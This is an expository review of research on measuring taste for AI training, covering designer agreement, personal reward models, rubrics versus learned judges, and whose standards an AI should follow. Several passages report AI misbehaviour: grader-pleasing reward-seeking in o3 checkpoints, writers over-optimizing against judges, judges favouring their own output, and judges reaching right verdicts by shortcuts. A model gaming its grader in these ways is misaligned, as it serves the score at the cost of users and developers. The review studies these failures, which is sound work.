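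On average, two designers on the same panel ranked a pair of images the same way about 58% of the time. They agreed about 55% of the time on color harmony and 61% on whether the text matched the brief. By the same measure, random users agreed about as much on sushi and somewhat more on films. Zhu and colleagues showed that the designers' agreement is very unlikely to be chance, but it is modest for professionals.

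Zhu and colleagues also looked for factions among the designers by counting cycles in which a majority preferred image A to B, B to C, and C to A. Five people ranking four images at random would produce a cycle on 21.1% of prompts. The designers produced one on 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers' rankings reflect a weak shared ranking plus noise, without factions.

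This conclusion goes too far, because two camps needn't produce cycles. If three designers always rank restrained posters first and two always rank them last, the majority vote always matches the three. A low cycle rate is evidence against three camps with rotating preferences, like the three groups of readers who ranked the phone-call stories. To look for two camps, researchers could check whether the same designers kept voting together across prompts.

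Zhu and colleagues also found one designer on each panel who stood out for disagreeing. On one panel, the two designers who disagreed most included the same person on all five criteria. If the designers did not really differ, this would happen with any designer only about one time in twenty, so that person may well have had unusual taste or been less careful. On the other panel, one designer was in the pair who disagreed most on three of the four criteria, which would happen by chance about three times in four. Asking these designers the same questions again could show whether they were careless or had firm but unusual preferences.

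### How well could a model match the panel?

Zhu and colleagues estimate that a single designer matches the majority 74.1% of the time, and they treat this as a ceiling for AI models. But each designer's own vote counts toward that majority, which raises the rate. Five people voting by coin flip would match their own majority 68.75% of the time.

It seems fairer to compare each designer with the other four. The panels were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1%, and split three to two on 46.6%. In a four-to-one split, four of the five designers match the rest. In a three-to-two split, each designer on the winning side sees the other four tied, and each designer on the losing side is outvoted. Counting a tie as half a match, the average is

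0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 ≈ 0.60

Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on the designers' choices, and it matched the majority 61.1% of the time. It may therefore predict the panel about as well as another designer would, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as 13 points short. But when all five designers agreed, the model matched them only 65.3% of the time, and another designer would probably do much better.

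Nine existing systems did worse, scoring between 49.9% and 54.3%. The best of them was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI-generated images. The people who made those comparisons presumably weren't choosing posters for a client, so more labels of the same kind might not help much.

How much experts agree also depends on the pairs they see. In a pilot study in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), three experts agreed on every pair of books, brand designs and technical products, and all five AI models got those pairs right. These pairs resemble Hume's comparison of Ogilby with Milton, where the gap in merit is so large that agreement is little evidence of anyone's delicacy. Wu and colleagues also reported a more basic flaw in the pilot. The better item came first in 95.6% of the 250 pairs, so a model with no taste could have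 scored 95.6% by always choosing the first.

### Experts who score differently

In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to imitate nine experts one at a time. Three worked in language research and six in the IT industry, with 6.4 years of experience on average. The experts scored AI-written business proposals based on patents for qualities such as innovativeness, technical validity and market size. Each expert's labels approximate the expert standard, but Lin and colleagues kept them separate instead of averaging them.

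A small language model given no examples predicted one expert's exact scores 33.8% of the time and another's only 2.3%. Training on a few of an expert's own scores raised accuracy from 9.4% to 45.9% for one expert, but only from 17.5% to 21.5% for another.

Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that experts have different styles of evaluation, and that disagreement between them isn't always noise. That is plausible, but exact scores reflect strictness as well as taste. Suppose a strict expert gives three proposals 1, 2 and 3, while a generous one gives them 3, 4 and 5. Their scores never match, although they rank the proposals identically. Asking experts which of two proposals is better would remove the effect of strictness.

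The experts also described their criteria in a questionnaire, but adding these descriptions to one of the training methods made the model less accurate for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also describe experts' judgments as unstable over time. If so, some of the disagreement comes from experts changing their judgments, and even a perfect record of what an expert said last month would not fully predict what they say today.

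### Two researchers, two reward models

A developer could avoid averaging people's tastes by training a separate reward model for each person. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) did this for two PhD researchers, who each rated 2,000 AI-generated research ideas from −2 to 2 by how much they liked them. The ideas came in groups of five, one group per request. The paper also trained reward models on ratings from three language models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how often each reward model correctly ordered pairs of ideas when a researcher preferred one to the other.

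| Researcher | Own reward model | The other researcher's | Those trained on AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 54.4% to 67.1% |
| PhD 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 45.8% to 62.0% |

Most of what each personal model learned seems to be taste that the two researchers share. Each researcher's own model did best, which Gu and colleagues take as evidence that it learned individual taste, but for PhD 1 it was only 1.9 points better than the other researcher's model. Even that gap may be slightly too large, because Gu and colleagues used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each model to keep and to measure the accuracy they reported.

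The models trained on AI ratings agreed much less with both researchers. Part of the gap may have other causes, since those models were also given a literature review with each idea, and the AI raters scored qualities such as novelty and feasibility instead of giving one overall rating. Still, the model trained on Haiku's ratings matched PhD 2's ordering of a pair of ideas less than half the time.

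Gu and colleagues then used the personal reward models to train idea generators. PhD 1 preferred their own generator's idea to one by GPT-4.1 in 19 of 30 pairs, and PhD 2 did so in 17 of 30. Someone choosing at random would pick the generator's idea at least 19 times about 10% of the time, and at least 17 times about 29% of the time. Neither PhD compared their own generator's ideas with those from the other PhD's generator, which would have been the most direct test of personal taste. The three AI raters made such comparisons, and each preferred the generator trained on its own ratings.

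These labels approximate the actual user's taste more closely than any of the others, because the people who rated the ideas are the people the generator is meant to serve. The raters' doctoral training gives them some practice and good sense, but Gu and colleagues measured only which ideas they liked.

An idealized advisor might choose differently from the PhDs. A researcher can love an idea and discover after three months that the experiment couldn't have worked. The PhDs rated the ideas before anyone had carried out the proposed studies, so their ratings resemble Ruth's opinion of Faulkner after thirty pages. Developers could approximate informed preferences by asking researchers to rate ideas again after trying some of them.

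### What Prolific could not predict

The largest study of individual differences, *The State of HUMAINE* (2026), comes from Prolific, a company that sells access to paid annotators and other research participants. Prolific would benefit if human preferences were hard to predict automatically, because customers who could predict them would need fewer annotators. The study covers 23,707 people in Britain and the United States. Each talked to two anonymous chatbots about anything they liked, then rated them on four aspects and picked a winner.

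The labels record what actual users prefer just after a conversation. Pooling them into one ranking gives an average rater's preferences. Prolific recruited from the general population and didn't select for any of the traits Hume thought a good critic needs.

Prolific's best methods predicted the winner in about 66% of 50,769 clear choices. Asking a language model to compare the two conversations directly changed accuracy by about a point, even when the model also saw the participant's earlier reasons. Sorting people into hidden groups didn't improve accuracy. Prolific also had a model explain people's choices and turned the explanations into features, such as whether a response committed to a recommendation. The explanations had sounded convincing only because the model already knew the winner. When a model scored the features without knowing the winner, they made the predictions 1.4 points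 worse.

The remaining third of choices could reflect noise, stable individual taste or qualities of the conversations that Prolific didn't measure. Prolific acknowledges this and plans to ask the same people about the same comparisons twice. Until it does, the 66% figure is compatible with people repeating their choices from about 55% to 100% of the time, as in the example of the tender and restrained stories.

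Prolific also says that people broadly agree on which response is better when they pick a winner. Its data can't show this directly, because participants judged only their own conversations. It notes that a single overall impression explains 65% of the variation in people's ratings, and says the match with 66% is probably not a coincidence. It may well be one, since the two percentages measure different things. A single impression could explain all the variation in ratings whether it was very easy or impossible to predict.

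There is better evidence for stable differences in how people decide. In about 42% of choices, nearly every aspect favored the winner. In 41%, some aspects favored the winner and the others were tied. In the other 17%, the participant preferred one response overall but rated its rival higher on at least one aspect. People repeated their own pattern 2.7 times as often as expected by chance. Some of this consistency may come from how people fill in forms, because a person who clicks the same side for every question will show a consistent pattern without having a consistent taste.

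Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judged. A developer who recruits a sample balanced by age and country may therefore still not get a balanced range of tastes.

Prolific measured one kind of prejudice, a liking for flattery. After adjusting for each chatbot's overall strength, it estimated that a response one standard deviation more flattering than an otherwise evenly matched one would win about 53% of the time. A response one standard deviation more effective would win about 56% of the time. Longer responses had no advantage. But language models scored the responses for flattery and effectiveness, so both estimates depend on the accuracy of those scores.

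### Models that prefer their own work

An AI judge may favor its own work, a prejudice Hume didn't need to consider. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and applies the standards it expects of human work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard for employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

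"Better" here means better by Epoch's standards, so the comparison relies on the verdicts of experts who know what the work is for. These experts are likely to have good sense and practice, but their own preferences also shape the standard.

The finding qualifies the idea that an AI judge is impartial between authors, since it may favor its own work. A model that has learned to favor tidy, complete-looking reports will tend to write them, and will then rate them highly even if it can't tell who wrote them. In that case, hiding the author's name won't help, because the bias comes from the model's taste.

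A developer could separate the two explanations by replacing the judge's own report with a similar one from another model. If the judge still prefers the AI report to the better human one, recognizing its own work can't be the reason. The developer could also put the judge's name on the human report and see whether the preference changes.

The results from Gu and colleagues suggest that shared taste is at least part of the problem. A reward model trained on Gemini's ratings ordered Haiku's pairs correctly 90.7% of the time, and one trained on Haiku's ratings ordered Gemini's correctly 91.3% of the time. Both were much less accurate on the two human researchers' pairs. Using a judge from a different AI company may therefore stop a model from grading its own work without making the grades much more like a person's.

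## Written criteria, learned judges and the effects of optimization

A reward model copies the taste of the people who supplied its labels. A developer who wants a different taste could write a list of criteria for a good story, called a rubric, and have an AI judge apply it. Anyone can read the rubric, object to an item and change it without collecting thousands of new labels.

But a rubric also reflects somebody's taste. The professionals' scoring scale in WritingPreferenceBench ranked originality above craft, and another scale could have done the reverse. Like Hume's rules of art, a rubric is a generalization about what has pleased people so far, so it can be wrong about new work. It also needs a capable reader, because a judge can't apply "avoids clichés" to the operator story without knowing how many other stories end on a dead line.

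### Three ways to predict a verdict

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of people's taste a rubric could capture. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments of them, from fiction, humor, journalism, law, mathematics, programming and academic research. The judgments, none of which were made for the study, are votes by ordinary readers, decisions by gatekeepers who accept or reject each submission, and selections by experts, such as prizes and best-of lists.

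On 28 tasks, such as predicting which stories readers voted up, the study compared three predictors:

- Programs measure features that code can check, such as how a story divides into paragraphs.
- Programs plus written criteria add an LLM judge, which scores each text on every criterion. A further model learns from the human verdicts how much each score should count.
- The full model is a language model trained on the texts and the verdicts, much like an ordinary reward model. One version also sees the criteria scores, and the study uses whichever version did better.

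Language models proposed most of the criteria after looking at texts and the verdicts on them. The most useful ones for stories included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, a rhythm that holds when someone reads the story aloud, and small tensions that make readers want to continue.

### How much the criteria capture

The results use a measure called AUC (area under the curve). Suppose we pick one story at random from those that readers voted up and another from those they didn't. The AUC is the chance that a predictor gives the first story the higher score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results for votes on r/WritingPrompts, the forum that also supplied LitBench's labels:

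| Predictor | AUC | Share of the full model's lead over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 0.609 | 37% |
| Programs plus criteria | 0.665 | 57% |
| Full model | 0.792 | 100% |

To get the last column, we subtract 0.5 from each AUC, because guessing already achieves that much. For the criteria, this gives

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

The remaining 43% is the articulability gap, the share of predictable preference that a model learns from examples but that the written criteria don't capture.

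Some of the full model's lead may have nothing to do with quality. Spangher and colleagues listed 70 features that they considered irrelevant to how good a story is, and removed from the full model's scores whatever those features could predict. Its AUC fell to 0.737, which changes the calculation to

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.737 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.237 ≈ 70%

This figure probably overstates how well the criteria perform. Their 0.665 is not corrected for length, and the correction also removes some real quality from the full model's scores, since a longer story can also be better.

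Deciding what is irrelevant also requires some taste. The listed features most closely linked to votes included staccato paragraphs and frequent blank lines. The fault log consists of short separate lines, so this correction could discount the form that makes it original. Spangher and colleagues accept that statistics cannot be used to determine whether such a feature is part of a work's quality, and they had a language model make the final decision.

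The list of criteria might also have been too short. As it grew from 8 items to 144, the AUC rose from 0.607 to 0.665 and then leveled off. The researchers adapted a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species, and it put the limit for a longer search at about 0.674. But when they added criteria from three other published search methods, the AUC reached 0.703, so the estimate was too low.

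That longer list of criteria captures 70% of the uncorrected full model's lead and 86% of the corrected one's. Some gap probably remains, but 57% is better read as the score of one list than as a limit on what people can put into words.

Other explanations accounted for less of the gap. When five LLM judges applied a shorter list of criteria, the AUC ranged from 0.619 to 0.660. Letting the weight of one criterion depend on another added almost nothing. This would allow for cases like repetition, which is a fault in most stories but conveys the plot in the fault log.

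### Votes also record popularity

The time of posting and a story's position in the thread predict votes with an AUC of 0.829, better than the full model, without using the story's text. The full model isn't given the time of posting, but the text might contain clues to it. When Spangher and colleagues compared only stories with similar positions, the full model's advantage over the criteria shrank by about 30%. When they removed everything that timing and position could predict, it shrank by more than 60%. This second adjustment may remove too much, because a popular author's stories could be both better and more visible.

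Votes therefore reflect both how readers judged a story and who happened to see it, and even a model that predicted votes perfectly would have learned both.

### Crowds and experts

Written criteria did better with expert judgments. Spangher and colleagues report no articulability gap for expert best-of lists in creative writing, in contrast to the 57% for crowd-rated stories. This is surprising if we think connoisseurs can recognize a good story but can't explain why it's good.

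However, the result for experts rests on one list, the Wigleaf Top 50, a selection of very short fiction. On that list, the programs scored 0.573, the criteria 0.605 and the full model 0.593. None of the three predicts the experts' choices well, so there was little predictable pattern in those choices for the criteria to miss.

The full model may also have had too few examples, since this dataset has only 1,568 stories. On the Reddit votes, increasing the training set from 6,000 to 76,867 stories raised a model's AUC from about 0.71 to about 0.80. If experts respond to something that is hard to state, a model might need many more than 1,568 stories to learn it.

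The contrast does appear elsewhere. The typical gap was larger for crowd votes than for expert selections in all six fields where the researchers could compare them, and gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in a decision. One explanation is the sociologist Harry Collins's argument that groups have norms people learn by taking part and can't fully write down. Another is that experts who have to defend their choices may favor qualities they can name. Their selections would then be easier to put into words partly because they had left out what they couldn't defend.

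Some crowd taste is fairly easy to state. In votes on jokes, written criteria captured about 85% of predictable preference, and one of the best predictors was whether the joke misdirects the reader before a reveal.

### What the criteria miss

Two people read texts on which the full model had done much better than the criteria, 50 per task, and described what those texts had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or novelty. These qualities are easy to name in a rubric, but the LLM judge had trouble detecting them.

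Novelty is particularly hard for a judge that reads one text at a time. When the researchers asked one such judge whether regular readers would find a joke's central move cheap or overused, it said yes for 99% of the jokes. Such a judge has the criterion but lacks what Hume called comparison, and it might do better if it could see other jokes from the same forum.

A second experiment suggests that the missing part can be put into words. A language model wrote a 60-word description of each story without seeing the votes, and the researchers trained a predictor on the descriptions instead of the stories. This predictor recovered 77% of the advantage that a model trained on the stories had over the criteria. In a smaller trial, removing all evaluative language from the descriptions made no difference.

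Words about a particular story can therefore convey most of what the criteria missed. A description of the fault log, for example, could mention what a reader can infer from the gaps between entries, which a general criterion is unlikely to cover.

However, the descriptions don't show how much readers will like what they describe, so the predictor had to learn that from votes. Someone can describe a story's contents and still be unable to write down how a reader should weigh them.

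Spangher and colleagues tested many explanations other than tacit knowledge, meaning what people know but can't put into words, and measured what those explanations didn't account for. They don't claim that this remainder is purely tacit knowledge. They note that no expert wrote a rubric for the study, so an experienced editor might produce a better one than their search did.

### When the criteria choose

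AUC measures ranking over a whole dataset, but a developer often wants only the best text. So Spangher and colleagues took groups of texts written for the same prompt or question, and used the criteria and the full model separately to choose the best one in each group. For stories, the full model's rate of choosing one that readers had voted up was about 6 percentage points higher. When only one of the two methods chose a voted-up story, it was the full model 1.5 times as often as the criteria. For predicting which research papers other researchers would cite, the ratio was 4.4 to 1.

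The full model picked winners more often than the criteria did in 13 of 16 tasks. They tied in two, and the criteria did better in one, a cartoon caption contest where neither predictor could see the cartoon.

The researchers then tested selection by written criteria alone. For each prompt, language models generated 18 candidates under various instructions, and the researchers mixed in human texts. On average, the full model's top-scoring candidate ranked higher than about 70% of the candidates on the criteria's scores, while the criteria's top-scoring candidate ranked higher than about 60% on the full model's scores. Choosing by the criteria therefore sacrifices more on the full model's scores than choosing by the full model sacrifices on the criteria's scores.

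For a prompt about a necromancer, the story ranked highest by the criteria was a scene between a master and an apprentice. About half of it was dialogue, and it got the highest possible score on every criterion for escalation and payoff and zero on both criteria for voice. The story ranked highest by the full model was a first-person account with no dialogue and the opposite scores. The criteria included voice, so the loss here came from the weight given to each quality. Over thousands of generated stories, the criteria favored escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favored rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

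This is suggestive, but nobody asked readers which of the generated stories they preferred, so both favorites could have been bad. The researchers also only ranked finished texts and didn't train a writing model on either set of scores.

### Training a writer against a learned judge

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained writing models. Their writer produces two stories for a prompt, a judge picks one, and training makes the chosen story more likely and the rejected one less likely. The process then repeats with new stories. The writer keeps changing in response to the judge's choices, so the judge soon has to compare stories unlike any it learned from.

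Checking each new story with human readers would have been expensive, so the researchers trained a large "gold" judge on LitBench's Reddit votes. They used its verdicts to train smaller judges, used those judges to train the writer models, and then had the gold judge rate the resulting stories. The gold judge is an imperfect substitute for human readers. It matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and nobody has shown that it is as accurate on stories by a heavily trained writer model.

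Among the smaller judges, those that reasoned before naming a winner matched the gold judge's verdicts on human stories more often, at every size, than those that named one immediately. One reasoning judge reached 64.7% agreement when trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning, as LitBench's reasoning judge had been, and 83.2% when its training rewarded correct verdicts.

The more accurate judges usually trained worse writers. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer trained by the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge, although only five of the eight differences were clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, which is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. At the average lead of 126 points, the gold judge would prefer the answer-only judge's writer about 67% of the time.

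More training could also make the same judge less useful for training a writer. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of pairs partway through its training and 82.3% at the end, but training with the earlier version produced the better writer.

The writers could also get worse as their own training continued. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. At those ratings, the gold judge would prefer the writer's peak version to its final version about 85% of the time. Researchers call this over-optimization, which means the writer keeps learning to score higher with its judge after it has stopped improving by the standard the judge was supposed to represent.

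A high gold rating didn't guarantee good writing either. In one of the most successful runs with an answer-only judge, 94% of the writer's stories at its peak began with the same line. The gold judge compares only two stories at a time, so it can't detect repetition across the whole set, which an editor reading them all would soon notice.

It is also unclear whether the answer-only judges really were better teachers. The gold judge gives its verdicts without reasoning, so it may share habits with the answer-only judges. Raychev and colleagues raise this possibility. When they had a different AI judge compare stories from two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only judge's writer in 42 of 80 cases, about half. The two types of judge also learned by different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference.

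### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

An accurate judge might be a poor teacher, possibly because it relies on shortcuts to reach its verdicts. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, looked for such shortcuts by comparing judges' reasons with people's. Experts had compared chatbot responses and explained their choices in writing, and the researchers had a language model split each explanation into separate points. An AI judge then listed its five main reasons for a verdict, and another model counted how many of the experts' points appeared among them.

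In one example, a user wants short advertisements for something called Tips, with the idea of playing in advance and a limit of 100. The experts preferred the second of two responses. They noted that the first left out the name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that the second left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller model o3-mini also chose the second response. O3 gave three of the experts' four points, but o3-mini gave none. O3-mini cited the emoji, the clear labels and the response's claim to be under 100 characters, though it did not count them.

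The two models would score the same on an accuracy test, but a writer trained by o3-mini could win by adding emoji and saying that it had followed the instructions. Wang and colleagues call this problem deceptive alignment, although a judge can rely on shortcuts without intending to deceive anyone, and nothing in the example suggests that o3-mini had that intention.

The best of the 19 models tested recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. On a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, the share of human reasons it recovered fell from 23.9% to 16.8%. On the general comparisons, the share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from about 18% to 62%.

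They then trained a judge with a reward that multiplied two scores, one for reaching the right verdict and one for giving the reasons humans gave, with the most important first. A wrong verdict therefore earned nothing, and a right verdict with irrelevant reasons earned very little. Rewarding the reasons alone had failed because the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

The new judge was more useful for training. A chatbot trained against it scored 69.1% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, compared with 62.0% for one trained against the verdict-only judge and 41.1% before either kind of training. An AI judge also scores that benchmark, so these results aren't direct evidence that readers would notice the improvement.

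It is also unclear how much of the gain was in taste. On creative writing, the new judge recovered only 25.3% of the human reasons, barely more than before training. Wang and colleagues suggest that many creative-writing prompts contain easily overlooked requirements, such as word limits. Training a model with a judge that checks word limits will make it follow instructions better, but won't necessarily make its writing more interesting.

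The reasons that Wang and colleagues used are about the two texts being compared, as the 60-word descriptions were, whereas a rubric is general. This difference may explain why their results seem to conflict with the evidence from CreativePreferences, where putting taste into words lost something. But people can also give reasons that didn't determine their choice. A reader may prefer the operator story for its rhythm and then praise its plot, which is easier to talk about, and a judge that learned to match this explanation would learn the wrong reason for the preference.

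### Writing for the grader

A model trained to write can exploit a judge's shortcuts without representing the judge, because training reinforces whatever the judge has preferred. A more capable model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested for this with versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often chose what the grader rewarded.

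The evidence comes from one run of one model, and the researchers planted the conflicting beliefs in it themselves. But reinforcement learning can evidently strengthen a model's tendency to please its grader. A mourner might ask a writing assistant for something simple to read at a funeral. If the assistant has become good at pleasing graders and has learned that its grader favors twists, it might write a twist even though it understood the request.

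Improving the grader's taste would only partly help with this. If the grader's preferences matched the mourner's, the assistant would write the right story, but it would still be writing to please the grader, so it could go wrong again as soon as their preferences differed.

### How an accurate judge can be a bad target

An accuracy test can favor the wrong judge. Suppose 2% of a writer's stories begin with the sentence "The telephone had been waiting all its life for this call", and every story that begins this way is worse than every story that doesn't. Judge A always prefers a story with this opening to one without it, but otherwise ranks stories perfectly. Only about 4% of random pairs contain one story of each kind, so A is right 96% of the time. Judge B doesn't have this bias and is right 80% of the time, with its mistakes spread randomly across pairs.

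A developer who looked only at accuracy would choose A. Suppose the writer produces 100 stories for each prompt and the judge selects the best. The chance that at least one of the 100 begins with the sentence is 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), and A will then select a story that does. If B compares every story with every other and keeps the one with the most wins, its random mistakes mostly cancel out, and the story it selects will usually be among the best.

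Training makes A's weakness matter more. Each time A rewards the sentence, the writer learns to use it more often. Once half of the stories begin with it, half of all random pairs contain one story with the sentence and one without, and A gets all of those wrong. Its accuracy on the writer's new stories has fallen from 96% to 50%, although A hasn't changed and would still score 96% on the original test pairs.

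Real judges have many weaknesses, and a developer usually won't know what they are. The developer should therefore check the judge against human readers throughout training and keep earlier versions of the writer in case a later one is worse. The readers should see several stories together, because they wouldn't notice a repeated opening if they saw only one.

A judge could even be right about every pair and still be a bad training target. Suppose most readers would choose the operator story over the fault log, and the judge predicts this correctly. A writer trained to win that comparison might produce hundreds of tender stories about people cut off mid-sentence. Any one of them could be better than the fault log, but anyone who had read fifty would probably prefer the log.

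## What gives a standard a claim on an AI system

Suppose a developer built a judge of stories with none of these weaknesses, one that always agreed with the best critics and noticed when fifty stories repeated one idea. A writing assistant still shouldn't necessarily produce whatever that judge prefers. An interior designer with much better taste in curtains than you isn't entitled to choose yours.

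Which judge is best is therefore a separate question from whose judgment an AI system should follow. Hume's and Firth's theories are mostly about the first question. The second is about authority. Carlsmith thought an idealized self has no authority until we grant it. People grant authority for many reasons besides good taste. For example, a host might let a guest choose the music because it's the guest's birthday.

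### What annotators are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, asks what the people who supply training labels are supposed to be doing. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Coyne describes three possibilities:

- Extension: annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every output themselves. If the designers think an annotator chose wrongly, they can simply overrule the choice.
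- Evidence: annotators help the designers find something out. This could be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or what a community believes or prefers.
- Authority: annotators decide on behalf of the public. Their vote gives the designers a reason to act even if the designers think the vote was mistaken.

A single annotator has no authority of this kind. Coyne thinks a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the company agrees to be bound by their judgments. Annotators with this authority are more like voters in an election than respondents to a poll, who only give evidence of people's preferences.

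The choice affects almost every step of collecting labels. For the phone-call stories, it might work like this:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | What disagreement means | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who choose as the designers would | Which story fits our style guide better? | Usually error | Keep the majority's choice |
| Evidence of quality | Skilled readers | Given what you know, which story is better? | Usually error | Keep the majority's choice |
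| Evidence of preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the public well | Which story would most readers prefer? | Real variety among readers | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Which story should the assistant write? | Real differences that a vote has to settle | By whatever rule is fair |

Of the 100 annotators, 60 chose the operator story and 40 chose the fault log. If they are all trying to guess what the designers would say, and each independently guesses right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. The 40 votes are then noise, and the developer can discard them. A reward model trained only on the majority's choice will keep widening the gap between the two stories' scores, because no label ranks the fault log higher.

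If the annotators are a sample of the public, the 40 votes are part of the finding, so the developer should keep them, which leaves the operator story with its lead of 0.41. If the annotators have authority, the developer can't decide what to do from the numbers alone. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to defend when people vote on many issues and the losers have other chances to win. In a divided population, the losers would not have those chances.

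Coyne finds all three roles in published work. The OpenAI researchers who trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they preferred annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which fits the evidence role better. Jury learning lets a developer specify which groups should decide and in what proportion. Coyne classes this as authority, although a developer who picks the jury keeps much control over the verdict.

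Problems arise when developers mix the roles. A company might recruit a representative panel, drop the members who disagree with its staff, and then tell customers that the public chose the result. Coyne calls this misattribution and worries that it lets companies shed responsibility for their own decisions. WritingPreferenceBench mixes the roles to a lesser degree. Its skilled annotators had to use a scoring scale that puts originality above craft, so labels that seem to be evidence of quality partly reflect the researchers' own taste.

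Coyne advises choosing the annotators' role according to the kind of standard involved. Where there is a fact to find or a community's view to report, annotators should give evidence. Where reasonable people keep disagreeing and nothing settles the matter, more evidence won't help, and either the designers or representatives of the public have to decide. Hume's blameless disagreements, in which good critics differ because of temperament, are of this second kind.

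### Six possible targets

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things an AI system could conform to. Suppose the mourner asks for "a short story about a last phone call" to read at the funeral.

| Target | What the system does | What the mourner might get |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Exactly what the user says | Any short story about a last phone call, even a horror story |
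| Expressed intentions | What the user means | A story that suits a funeral |
| Revealed preferences | What the user's behavior suggests they prefer | A crime story, if the mourner usually opens those |
| Informed preferences | What the user would want if informed and rational | The story they would choose if they knew how the family would react |
| Interests | What is objectively best for the user | Whatever would most help them grieve, which may not be a story |
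| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines that | A story that also spares an uncle whose last call with her was a quarrel |

Following instructions literally can go badly wrong. Gabriel mentions an AI system that was trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game and went round in circles collecting points, never finishing the race. Following people's intentions is better, but people can intend foolish or cruel things.

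Revealed preferences have the advantage of coming from behavior that developers can observe. But many different sets of preferences would explain the same behavior, and people choose things that harm them or restrict others. People also adapt to what they have. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had few opportunities may be more easily reconciled to deprivation. Ruth's contentment after five years of nothing but thrillers is a milder example of this adaptation.

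Informed preferences would avoid many of these errors, but Gabriel has three objections. Developers can't observe such preferences, so they have to correct the ones they can observe, which requires a standard. People who are well informed and reason well can also have any goal, including hurting others. A richer idea of rationality might exclude bad or worthless goals, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but philosophers disagree about what it excludes.

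The objection about harmful goals is less serious for taste than for most things, since nobody is hurt when a reader prefers the fault log. It still matters, because a fully informed user could want a cruel and very funny poem about a colleague. The bigger difficulty is the need for a standard of correction, which made it so hard to decide whether to give annotators a second reading, a writing course or a discussion.

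Gabriel finds more agreement about people's interests, which include health, shelter, education and friendship. But stealing can be in someone's interest, so he thinks interests need moral limits. He favors principles that combine several of the targets. He thinks the main task is to find a fair way for people who disagree to choose those principles, rather than to discover the true moral theory.

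### Measuring what informed people would say

Skorburg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *The alignment problem's problem*, reply that Gabriel dismissed idealized preferences too quickly. They defend a theory based on idealized observers, and propose an empirical method for approximating what such observers would prefer. The same two philosophers had already set out a method of this kind for deciding which patient should get a donated kidney. As Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe it in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, it has four main steps:

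1. Ask the public and medical staff which features of a patient should affect the decision and which shouldn't.
2. Edit the answers into a clear list, and check the list with new participants.
3. Show people pairs of patients for whom the features conflict, let them choose a patient or flip a coin, and train a model to predict each person's choices.
4. Correct the model for ignorance, confusion and bias.

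The fourth step is idealization. To measure ignorance, researchers give participants different amounts of information and see how their choices change. To measure confusion, they describe patients by three, six or nine features and check whether a participant gives a feature great weight only when there are many to consider. To reduce bias, they hide features that participants consider irrelevant, such as race and religion, and look for indirect effects of those features.

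The idea comes partly from Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who wrote in 1976 that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg report that a study that year confirmed his prediction. Some predictions about what better-informed people would think can therefore be tested.

This is a good answer to Gabriel's worry about where the corrections come from. Most people already accept that ignorance and bias make a judgment worse, so correcting for them applies standards people already hold. The method answers his worry about harmful goals mainly by requiring the observer to be impartial. But this changes the target, because an impartial observer's preferences may not match those of any particular user, however well informed.

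The method would work quite well for taste where readers agree about what shouldn't count. Most would probably accept that the author's fame and the order of the stories are irrelevant. They would be less likely to agree on whether making them cry should count in a story's favor. People in the kidney surveys similarly disagreed about whether a patient's criminal record or number of dependents should matter, and the method can show such a disagreement but not resolve it.

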